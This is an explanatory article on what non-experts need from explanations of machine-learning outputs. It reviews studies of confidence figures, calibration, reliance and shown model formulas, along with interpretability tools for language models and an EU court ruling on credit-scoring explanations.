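# What people without AI training need to be told when they act on a model's output

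## The people, the kinds of explanation and the measures of success

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data, and its inner workings are often too complicated for anyone to read directly. People without AI training still act on these outputs. For example, a patient might photograph a mole on her forearm with a phone app that labels it "probably harmless", and then have to decide whether to see a doctor.

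The company behind the app could also show her the model's formula, the features of the photograph that affected the verdict, similar moles, how often the app has missed a cancer, or a percentage next to the verdict. Which of these would help depends partly on the reader.

### Patients, doctors and developers

Her family doctor might run the same photograph through the same app. He knows what a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) looks like and she does not, but neither knows how the model works. Both are therefore non-expert decision-makers, meaning people who must decide or act on a model's output without training in machine learning. In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of more than 100 studies, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that many researchers sort participants only into "domain experts" and "lay users", although knowledge of AI matters too. The doctor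 can check a stated reason against the skin in front of him. Someone who knows machine learning but no dermatology can't do that, but she might ask whether the app's training photographs included skin like the patient's.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes five groups with a stake in a system: users, developers, deployers, regulators and the parties its outputs affect. The patient with the phone is both a user and an affected party. A loan applicant is often only an affected party, because a bank employee reads the output.

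*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, and found that the explanation tools in use mostly served machine-learning engineers who were debugging their own models. One reason was that the explanations often clashed with what specialists in the subject believed, in part because the model had picked up an accidental correlation. An engineer who learns this can repair the model, but a customer can do very little with it. The interviews are several years old and many of the organisations belonged to one industry partnership, so the share of tools that mainly serve engineers may have changed. However, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) still describes translating internal signals into meaningful concepts as a critical bottleneck. For example,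 a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, and a map of active pixels doesn't show this.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a finished model with a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained it. The decision-makers who will use the model want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened, and whether they can trust the data under all conditions.

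### Kinds of explanation content

The content of an explanation is what a person learns from it besides the model's output. The format is how that content is presented, so the same 4% risk can appear as a sentence, a coloured bar or a spoken message. The table lists the main kinds of content, using an invented mole app and figures as examples.

| Kind of content | What the patient would see | What she could do with it |
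|---|---|---|
| Parameter-level detail: the model's internal numbers | "Score = 0.9 × width in mm + 1.4 × number of colours − 8" | Recalculate the score, if she can measure the mole |
| Reasons for one output: the grounds for this particular prediction | "The edge is smooth and the colour is even" | Look at the mole and check |
| Similar examples: reasons that work by comparison | Four photographs of moles like hers, each with a doctor's diagnosis | Compare them by eye |
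| What would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation) | "With a ragged edge, the result would have been 'see a doctor'" | Watch for that change over the coming months |
| Past accuracy and known weak spots | "In tests the app missed 8 of 100 melanomas, and more of them on dark skin" | Discount the result if her case is a weak spot |
| Confidence figure | "96% likely to be harmless" | Weigh the risk against the trouble of a visit |

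Parameter-level detail covers coefficients (the numbers by which a formula multiplies each input), the equivalent weights in a neural network, and activations (the values a network computes from a particular input). Only simple models have a formula short enough to print. Networks that classify photographs commonly have millions of weights, and a list of them would be no use to the patient or her doctor.

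For a model of that size, a second program usually has to work out the reasons afterwards. One widely used method, LIME, alters parts of the input and records how the output changes. For the mole, it would cover patches of the photograph, run the model on each altered copy, and fit a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches were visible. The patches with the largest weights are presented as the reasons. The patient receives an approximation of how the model behaves on images close to her photograph, and Lai and colleagues note that researchers have doubts about how faithful such approximations are.

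Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write reasons along with an answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* that such a model can make its explanation more or less persuasive regardless of how likely the answer is to be right.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a tool searches for a small change to the input that would flip the output. These explanations best suit a loan applicant, who may be able to earn more or borrow less. The patient cannot choose the shape of her mole, so for her the explanation describes a warning sign to look out for. The smallest change that would flip the output may also be impossible to make in real life. Bhatt and colleagues found that many tools made crude approximations or returned the nearest case in the training data with the opposite result.

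Past accuracy can mislead badly. If 95 of every 100 moles in a test are harmless, an app that answers "harmless" every time is 95% accurate and misses every cancer. The patient needs to know what share of melanomas the app missed. Developers also measure accuracy on data they set aside beforehand, and the photos she takes with her phone in her bathroom may look nothing like the ones in that set.

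### Usefulness, autonomy and control

People want different things from explanations. Langer and colleagues collected the goals of explanations from more than 100 publications, and the goals they list for users include usefulness, autonomy and controllability. Their one-line descriptions add little to the terms themselves (for usefulness, "have useful systems"), so each term needs a working definition.

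Information is practically useful if it changes what the person can do, such as giving the model a better input or checking a doubtful answer. "Hair covers part of the mole; retake the picture" and "the app is unreliable on moles under 3 mm" are both useful in this way. Autonomy is the person's freedom to reach a decision and make it their own, including the freedom to refuse the advice. Control is their power to change the model's input, how it works or its output.

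These can conflict. Suppose the app has a slider for how cautious it should be. At the cautious end, it flags so many harmless moles that the patient, after three wasted visits to the clinic, drags the slider down. She has used her control, but the app will now miss more melanomas, so its output has become less useful to her. Suppose instead that the company removes the slider and the app automatically books an appointment whenever it flags a mole. She may reach a doctor sooner, but the company has made the decision for her. Lai and colleagues describe a real scheduling assistant with a similar control, which let users choose between more false alarms and more missed meeting requests.

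They also mention researchers who withheld the model's prediction altogether to leave people as much agency as possible. That protects autonomy but hides what may be the most useful thing the model produces. Little is known about how much explanations support autonomy in practice. Nine of the publications in the collection by Langer and colleagues claim that they do, but none tested the claim.

### Three numbers with one name

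A confidence figure is a number or phrase for how likely an output is to be right, or how likely an event is to happen. These are two different quantities, and people also use the word "confidence" for a third.

The chance of an event, such as a mole being a melanoma, is different from the chance that a model's answer is right. If an app has only two possible answers, "melanoma" and "harmless", each chance can be calculated from the other, so an app that finds a 30% chance of melanoma could truthfully show "harmless, 70% confidence". Most people would find that fairly reassuring, but most people told of a 30% chance of cancer would ring a doctor at once. With more than two possible answers, the confidence in the top answer may no longer reveal the chance of cancer. If the app gives 50% to an ordinary mole, 30% to a harmless age spot and 20% to melanoma, its top answer has a 50% chance of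 being right, while the chance of cancer is 20%. The patient needs the 20%, because she has to compare it with her decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given her own gains and losses.

An estimate of a quantity, such as how much a mole will grow in a year, can come with a range. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) distinguishes two kinds. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed feature of a whole population, such as the average growth of all moles of this type. A prediction interval is a range for the next single case, such as the growth of this patient's mole. Four times as much data makes the confidence interval roughly half as wide but hardly changes the prediction interval, because individual moles still differ however well researchers know the average. A patient who mistakes the narrow range for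 the average for a prediction about her own mole will be far too sure of how much it will grow.

The analyst chooses the "95%" in a 95% interval in advance. It is the share of such intervals that would capture their target if the procedure were valid and repeated many times. It also doesn't measure how sure the model is about her. *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024) reports a user study in which participants wanted more help connecting the word "likelihood" with an "uncertainty interval", and some could not tell two kinds of interval apart. They also asked for the model's historic accuracy.

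A model's historic accuracy across all cases and its confidence in a single case are different measures, and neither can replace the other. *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models* (2024) gives the example of a heart disease model with an accuracy of 0.92. Its "low risk" prediction rested on 1,519 cases in the data for one group of patients and on 19 for another. A patient in the smaller group who was told only the accuracy would not know how little evidence there was for people like her.

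### Calibration

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the stated frequency matches the observed one. Suppose the app shows "70% likely to be harmless" for ten different moles, and a laboratory later examines all ten. If seven prove harmless, the figure matches the result. The app looks overconfident if only five are harmless, and underconfident if nine are.

Ten cases are weak evidence of calibration, though. If the app is perfectly calibrated and the moles are independent, exactly seven of the ten will be harmless only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer will be harmless about 15% of the time. It takes hundreds of cases to distinguish poor calibration from chance.

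A well-calibrated figure can also be useless. If nine in ten of the moles that people photograph are harmless, an app that shows "90% likely to be harmless" on every picture is perfectly calibrated, but no patient learns anything from it about her own mole. A good figure has to be calibrated and has to differ between dangerous and safe cases. Lai and colleagues observed in 2021 that studies of people using AI advice seldom discussed calibration, although the probabilities from some deep neural networks tend to be too high.

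### How studies judge success

Researchers have used four main yardsticks to decide whether an explanation worked.

Stated preference is the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate how much they liked or trusted what they saw, or how much they felt it helped them. They can also rate their own understanding, but a stricter measure is to show them a new case and have them predict the model's output. Even this test doesn't measure what the patient using the mole app needs, because she could learn to predict the app's answer on every mole and still not know when that answer is wrong.

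Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Final accuracy is the share of decisions the person gets right with the model's help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses this measure to define the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average accuracy with it minus their average accuracy without it.

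People can rely on a model more without making more accurate decisions. Suppose a model is right on 70 of 100 two-way choices. Without explanations, people follow 60 of the 70 right outputs and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. They reject the other 10 wrong outputs, so they make 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions. If explanations make the model more convincing, people might follow 66 of the right outputs and 26 of the wrong ones, which gives 66 + 4 = 70 correct decisions. Reliance has risen from 80 to 92 in 100, but accuracy hasn't changed. Marusich and colleagues found roughly this pattern with 320 participants. Written explanations raised reliance on both right and wrong predictions and did not meaningfully change accuracy.

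That doesn't always hold. When *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed older data on spotting deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. They added little in a second task, judging whether a text was positive or negative, apparently because they held little information that people did not already have. Final accuracy also has limits as a measure. It counts a missed melanoma and a needless clinic visit as one error each, and it doesn't measure whether the person felt free to refuse.

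Asking people which explanation they prefer can be misleading, because they may prefer one that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals with AI advice. Of these people, 63% preferred the version that listed the ingredients it had recognised over the version that showed similar meals. But when the advice was wrong, they gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar meals. The researchers suspect that people followed the advice without checking it because the lists took more effort to check, and perhaps also that they assumed the more demanding system was more competent.

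A feeling of understanding is no safer a guide. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found that explanations changed how predictable a system felt to people but did not make their predictions of its behaviour more accurate. People in the study who found the system more predictable did tend to predict it better, but an explanation can change the feeling without improving the skill. So higher ratings after a company adds explanations are not evidence that its customers make better decisions.

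Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found that only 128 of them, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so the true share is probably higher, but even a tenfold correction would bring it to just 7%. Many of the 128 did little more than ask participants whether the method seemed explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was plainly worse.

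## Apartment prices: showing people the model's formula

A company can explain a simple model by showing people its formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether that helps lay people. In four experiments, 3,800 people in the United States estimated what apartments had sold for. Most saw a model's prediction, and some also saw the numbers inside the model. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses by recording them before collecting data, so they could not decide afterwards which comparisons counted as the test.

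### Same predictions, different presentation

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York and had sold between 2013 and 2015. For each one, participants saw the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the floor area, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature it uses by a coefficient and adds up the results.

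In the first experiment's 2×2 design, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

If the eight-feature model had made better predictions, people might have followit for that reason rather than because of how it was presented. The researchers therefore fitted the two-feature model first and kept its coefficients for bathrooms and floor area when they built the larger one. They then picked apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. For all but one odd apartment, everyone who had a model saw the same predicted price, so any difference in behaviour must come from the presentation.

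Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each estimate. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

The researchers measured three outcomes. The first was how well people could simulate the model, measured by the gap between their guess of the model's price and the price it gave. The second was how closely people followed the model on the ten ordinary apartments, measured by the gap between its price and their own estimate. Following it helped because the model was more accurate than they were. The third was the same gap on the last two apartments, which were unusual. The model priced these far too high, so a larger gap was better.

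### An apartment that breaks the formula

The instructions for the two-feature model gave $350,000 per bathroom and a fixed deduction of $260,000. The predictions in the paper's appendix imply $1,000 per square foot. The whole formula is therefore:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

It works well for an ordinary home. One of the practice apartments had one bathroom and 750 square feet, which gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000, and it sold for $849,000. To provoke a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet:

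3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants saw this figure rounded to $1.5 million. The formula would give $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000, although they would take up much of the living space.

The formula overshoots because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the home. Extra bathrooms usually come with a large apartment. The five ordinary two-bathroom apartments in the experiment had between 1,140 and 1,990 square feet. The $350,000 probably also reflects other features that buyers pay for in such homes and that a cramped one-bedroom apartment lacks.

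The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula gives $1,190,000, but it sold for $649,000, less than the practice apartment of the same size with only one bathroom. The invented apartment has no sale price, so the model's exact error on it is unknown, but it is very likely several hundred thousand dollars.

Anyone who can see the coefficients can do this arithmetic and notice that the bathrooms account for most of the price. The researchers expected that showing people the coefficients would help them catch the error.

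### What people did with the formula

The table gives the averages from the first experiment. The three middle columns cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| Group | People | Error in guessing the model's output | Distance from the model's price | Error in own estimate | Own estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
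| Eight features, visible | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 | lower than with a model |

Seeing the coefficients helped people guess the model's output only when there were two, which left two multiplications and a subtraction to do in one's head. People who saw all eight had too many multiplications to do that way, and they were the worst of the four groups at guessing the output.

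Being able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The preregistered comparison was between the two-feature visible group and the eight-feature hidden group, whose distances from the model's price ($155,000 and $151,000) did not differ reliably. The two-feature visible group did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. All four groups would have gained by following the model more closely. Someone who copied its rounded price for all ten ordinary apartments would have been off by about $165,000 on average, while participants with a model were off by $232,000 or more.

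On the three-bathroom apartment, showing people the coefficients made them worse at catching the model's error. The two groups that saw the coefficients gave prices averaging about $1.43 million, compared with about $1.31 million for the two groups that didn't, so the people who could see where the mistake came from stayed closer to the model's mistaken price. The published test statistics imply an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. Seeing the prediction at all also seems to have raised people's estimates, since those with hidden coefficients still gave very high prices and those with no model gave lower ones.

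For the real two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the coefficients gave estimates further from the true sale price than people who didn't, but their estimates were not reliably closer to or further from the model's prediction.

New York prices are unfamiliar to most Americans, so the second experiment divided all the prices by ten and repeated the test with 750 new people. The results were much the same. The model's price for the three-bathroom apartment was now $150,000. The groups that saw the formula estimated $146,000 with two features and $136,000 with eight, while the groups that didn't see it estimated $132,000 and $122,000. The harm from showing the formula was about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in stated confidence did not recur.

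### When people commit to an estimate first

The third experiment measured reliance in another way. Someone whose final estimate is close to the model's price may have moved a long way to get there, or may have started there. Weight of advice, a standard measure in research on advice-taking, separates the two cases:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

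Suppose a person first estimates $900,000, sees a model price of $1.5 million, and settles on $1.2 million. They have moved $300,000 of the $600,000 between their estimate and the model's price, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price.

This measure requires a first estimate that the model has not influenced. In a small trial run, people saw the model after each apartment, and those who were shown two coefficients soon made first estimates closer to its predictions. They had apparently learned the coefficients and applied them to the next apartment. The researchers therefore had participants estimate the prices of all twelve apartments before showing them any model.

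Of the 1,000 people in this experiment, 999 provided usable data, with about 200 in each group. Weight of advice averaged 0.64 in both visible groups, 0.55 in the hidden group with two features and 0.60 in the hidden group with eight. The preregistered comparison (0.64 against 0.60) again showed no reliable difference. However, when the paper's appendix compares both visible groups with both hidden ones, people who saw coefficients moved further towards the model (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand experiments). In the first experiment, the equivalent comparison found the opposite, as the visible groups stayed further from the model's price (p = 0.016). So whether a visible formula changes how closely people follow good predictions may depend on the procedure, and there is little sign of a dependable benefit.

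A fifth group saw the eight-feature hidden model's prices labeled "Human Expert". They followed the prices about as closely (0.61) as people who thought the prices came from a model.

The harm from seeing the model's formula did not appear in this experiment. People who saw the formula corrected the model on both unusual apartments about as well as people who didn't see it.

### A warning about unusual apartments

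The researchers had two possible explanations for why the harm did not appear. The first was information overload. The coefficients might have crowded the screen, so that people no longer noticed the strange combination of rooms, whereas in the third experiment they had already looked at each apartment once without a model.

The second was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's output stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. Those who simulated the model well would have been looking at a number close to the inflated price. Those who couldn't see the coefficients often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, and guessed lower. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the person's own first estimate.

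The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. It included two invented apartments, the 726-square-foot one from before and a new 350-square-foot one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced at $1.1 million. About half the participants saw a message that marked these two apartments as possible outliers, meaning cases unlike the rest.

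| Average estimate | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the wrong price than people who didn't, by about $110,000 per apartment, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. The warning lowered estimates in every group, most of all among people who saw the coefficients, and there was no longer a reliable difference between them and those who didn't.

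### Overload or anchoring?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation. In their fourth experiment, the harm persisted when people had no guess of their own to anchor on. This gives their view some support, because it means anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation.

But if people missed the odd layout because the screen overloaded them, those with eight visible coefficients should have missed it more often than those with two. Instead, the people with two stayed closest to the wrong price in both experiments ($1.48 million against $1.38 million in the first). Anchoring fits this better, since the people with two coefficients were the best at simulating the model. Another possible reason is that the eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for total rooms. This looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know how regression handles overlapping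 features, and it could have made people doubt the model in general. On ordinary apartments, the people who saw eight coefficients followed the model least and made slightly larger errors than the other groups with a model.

Two coefficients and a deduction are not much to read, so "overload" may be too strong a word for what happened in the fourth experiment. The formula may also have made the price look justified, though none of the experiments tested this. Someone who checks the sum and gets $1,516,000 has confirmed the arithmetic, but can easily mistake that for confirming the price. A warning that the apartment is unusual would help under either explanation, so we can't tell from the message's success which one is right. The researchers did not record where people looked or how they reasoned.

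The practical advice is less uncertain than the mechanism. The researchers suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone requests them. Their fourth experiment directly supports the first suggestion. Warnings would be less reliable in practice, though. The researchers knew which apartments were odd because they had invented them, but a company would need a second program to detect odd inputs. That program would miss some of them and flag some ordinary ones.

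The experiments are also a limited guide to decisions with real stakes. Participants received a flat fee, so a bad estimate didn't reduce their pay. They used the model for only one session, whereas an estate agent who worked with the same formula for a year might learn that it goes wrong on bathrooms.

### Experiments in which seeing the workings helped

Other research is more favourable to openness. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues tested ways of explaining a university admissions model to non-experts. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) reports that people understood the model better when they could either see its workings or interact with it. Those who saw the workings did not feel that they understood it better, possibly because of the amount of information. Schuff, Adel and Vu found the reverse, with people feeling that they understood better when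 they did not. The admissions experiment measured understanding and trust, but did not test whether people made better decisions.

Seeing a model's coefficients can also give people more control over its output. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people edited reviews to make a model less confident in its original classification. One model gave each word a weight and added up the weights. People who had seen these weights during training lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. A second model was based on BERT, a neural network with no readable formula. Popular explanations of its individual outputs did not help, but people were able to manipulate it after the researchers trained a simple model to imitate it and showed them that model's weights. For this task, an overview of which words matter in general was apparently more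 useful than explanations of individual outputs.

This result is encouraging for someone who wants to change an output, such as a loan applicant. But the apartment buyer needs to know when the output is wrong, which is a different skill from knowing how to raise or lower it.

Evidence about decisions is thinner. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), 280 people predicted demand for bikes using a model that was either transparent or a black box. Their average error was 108.8 with the transparent model and 115.9 with the black box, and it was lower with the transparent model under each of the three rules about how far people could adjust the predictions. The paper suggests that people learned from the transparent model's plots how the inputs relate to demand, much as the apartment participants seem to have learned the price of a bathroom. However, individual errors varied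 so much that chance could easily produce a gap of this size; a simple comparison of the two averages gives a t-value of about 1.2.

How much an explanation helps may also depend on the difficulty of the task. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) studied a system that turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. The more transparent explanations helped participants with hard questions but were weak on extra-hard ones. This is discouraging, because the hardest questions are where people most need explanations to help.

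Explaining a model's failures is another option. The thesis *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed some users of a sales-forecasting model why it makes large errors. These users agreed more often that they understood the errors, but their trust in the model and their willingness to support its use did not change. That may be reasonable, since a person can learn where a model fails and still have good reason to use it elsewhere. However, the study asked only about attitudes and did not test whether people relied on the model less when it was likely to fail.

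### What people read into an explanation

An explanation can be accurate and easy to understand, and people may still draw a conclusion from it that it doesn't support. Xuan and colleagues tested this with 200 people and two simple models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that produces a probability) and a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions). They used four kinds of explanation:

- the structure of the model itself
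- a picture of which inputs lead to which output
- a counterfactual explanation
- feature importance, meaning how much each input matters

For every explanation, participants judged two statements, one about information the explanation contained and one about something it left open. For example, a counterfactual explanation might state that an applicant would get the loan with $200 more income a month. That doesn't mean income is the model's most important feature, but some people infer that it is.

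Participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation contained than what it left open. They understood feature importance and the picture best, but also over-interpreted these two most often. The model's structure and the counterfactual were harder to understand, but fewer people over-interpreted them. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues used simple models and faithful explanations, so they could rule out the possibility that the explanations had misrepresented the models.

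People could make at least two errors of this sort with the apartment formula. A homeowner who reads "$350,000 per bathroom" might conclude that adding a second bathroom would raise the home's value by $350,000. But the coefficient describes a pattern across existing apartments and doesn't predict the effect of a renovation. Someone might also assume that the feature with the largest coefficient matters most. In a 1,000-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, the floor area contributes $1 million to the sum and the bathroom $350,000, although the coefficient for floor area is only $1,000. A company that anticipated these errors could prevent each with one sentence.

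### Looking inside a language model

A large language model can have 70 billion parameters, so nobody can show its users a readable formula. Researchers can instead show what happens inside the model for one input. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) built a website that offers two techniques for doing this to people without an AI background.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called activations. After the last layer, a final step converts the activations into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those with high scores. The first technique, the logit lens, applies this final step early to show which tokens would score highest if processing stopped at, say, layer 10 or 20. *Understanding AI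 from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of AI models, groups the logit lens with methods that describe activations in natural language, an approach it considers particularly accessible to human users.

For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens at layer 20 of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". This suggests the model has already linked the tower to its location. But the readout is approximate. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks high at layer 20, and the model may use information that never appears among the top tokens.

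The second technique, activation patching, tests whether the model uses what the lens shows. The user copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model normally answers "Rome". When the user drags the activation at "Tower" from the other prompt onto the last part of "Colosseum" at the same layer, the answer becomes "Paris", so that activation carried enough information to change the city. The test covers one position, one layer and one pair of prompts, and it doesn't show that the model stores the information only there.

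Lincroft and colleagues compared their website, PatchLens, with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive tool that shows the parts of a language model at work. Transformer Explainer's developers had earlier found that its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who learned from static blog posts or videos. In the new comparison, 32 people used PatchLens and 29 used Transformer Explainer for part of an hour-long session. None of the 61 had a formal AI background. Afterwards they answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

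The PatchLens group got 7.44 right on average and the Transformer Explainer group 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. Transformer Explainer could therefore have a sizeable advantage or none, but a substantial advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. People in the Transformer Explainer group were also more interested in learning about AI at the start. Nobody took the test beforehand, so it can't show how much either group learned.

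PatchLens did better in other respects. Of its 32 users, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. PatchLens users also reported slightly lower mental demand. They complained mostly about the controls, while Transformer Explainer users more often struggled with the technical terms.

PatchLens users rated their understanding about as highly as the other group did, although they answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group answered 67%. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to use such displays as explanations. One of the topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest and overrated themselves most was the difference between a model being confident and being correct. That topic matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, but only two questions covered it, so the result could be a fluke.

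All of this concerns learning. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept a model's answer, and research is divided on whether lessons about language models improve such decisions. Lincroft and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from adopting its wrong recommendations and made them ignore correct ones more often. They also cite a 2026 study by Clerc and colleagues, in which a two-hour workshop that taught students to question a model's answers made them better at judging those answers. The workshop was longer than the lesson and may have given students more practice at checking, so we can't tell from comparing them whether knowing how a model works makes a difference.

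The closest experiment to showing people a model's internals while they make a decision involved people designing their own chatbots. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny (2025) computed scores for traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). To find the pattern of activations for a trait, the method gives a model opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic and to be cold, and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The trait's score measures how strongly that pattern appears when the model reads a user's instructions for a new chatbot.

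People misjudged how strongly their chatbots would show 11 of the 15 traits that the study could analyse, so they evidently lacked information that the scores could supply. They were enthusiastic about the display, and it raised their trust in the chatbots. Higher trust is a benefit only if the chatbots deserve it. The apartment experiments give a reason to check, because people who saw more of the model were worse at catching its largest mistakes. No published experiment appears to have shown non-experts logit-lens readouts or patching results while asking them to accept or reject a language model's answers.

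## Credit refusals: what the law says an applicant must be told

The people who estimated apartment prices could do little with the model's coefficients except check its arithmetic. A refused loan applicant can do more, because the model's inputs describe her own life. She can correct an error in her data, contest the decision, or change her finances and apply again. To correct an error, she has to know which data the lender used. To contest the decision, she also has to know how those data led to it. Before she reapplies, she needs to know how much her finances would have to change.

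The European Union and the United States both give refused applicants a right to some of this information, but neither requires the lender to disclose the model's formula.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

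CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose any more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. Neither explained why she was refused a €10 contract. A federal court ruled against the company in 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information. CK then sued to have the ruling enforced, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

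Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a person demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. This right applies when a company makes the decision solely by automated means and the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

The judges compared how translations of the law render the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use a word meaning "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can mean either easy to understand or of some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to be both intelligible and useful.

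### Why a formula is not enough

An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed the minimum the company should disclose. The list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. The Vienna court worried that without such a check, a company could give an applicant a false explanation without being caught.

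The Court of Justice instead started from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons. It also requires companies to communicate concisely and in plain language. The judges concluded that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this requirement.

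A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Having a complicated model does not excuse it from this duty. For credit profiles, the judges suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges did not make it compulsory.

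The word "actually" matters in CK's case because it rules out a simple explanation that doesn't match the real calculation. If the phone operator received a different profile from the one CK was sent, the company has to give her the operator's version and explain the difference.

But CK would have trouble finding out that it didn't match. With the expert's list, she or someone she hired could have recalculated the score. With a plain-language account, she can check her own data but mostly has to trust the company about how it used them. The judges cared more that applicants could understand the explanation than that they could verify it. That is probably right for most applicants, since seeing the coefficients did little to help people notice the apartment model's mistakes. Still, a company could give the customer a plain account and the formula to someone qualified to check it.

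A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must show the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the judges held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule.

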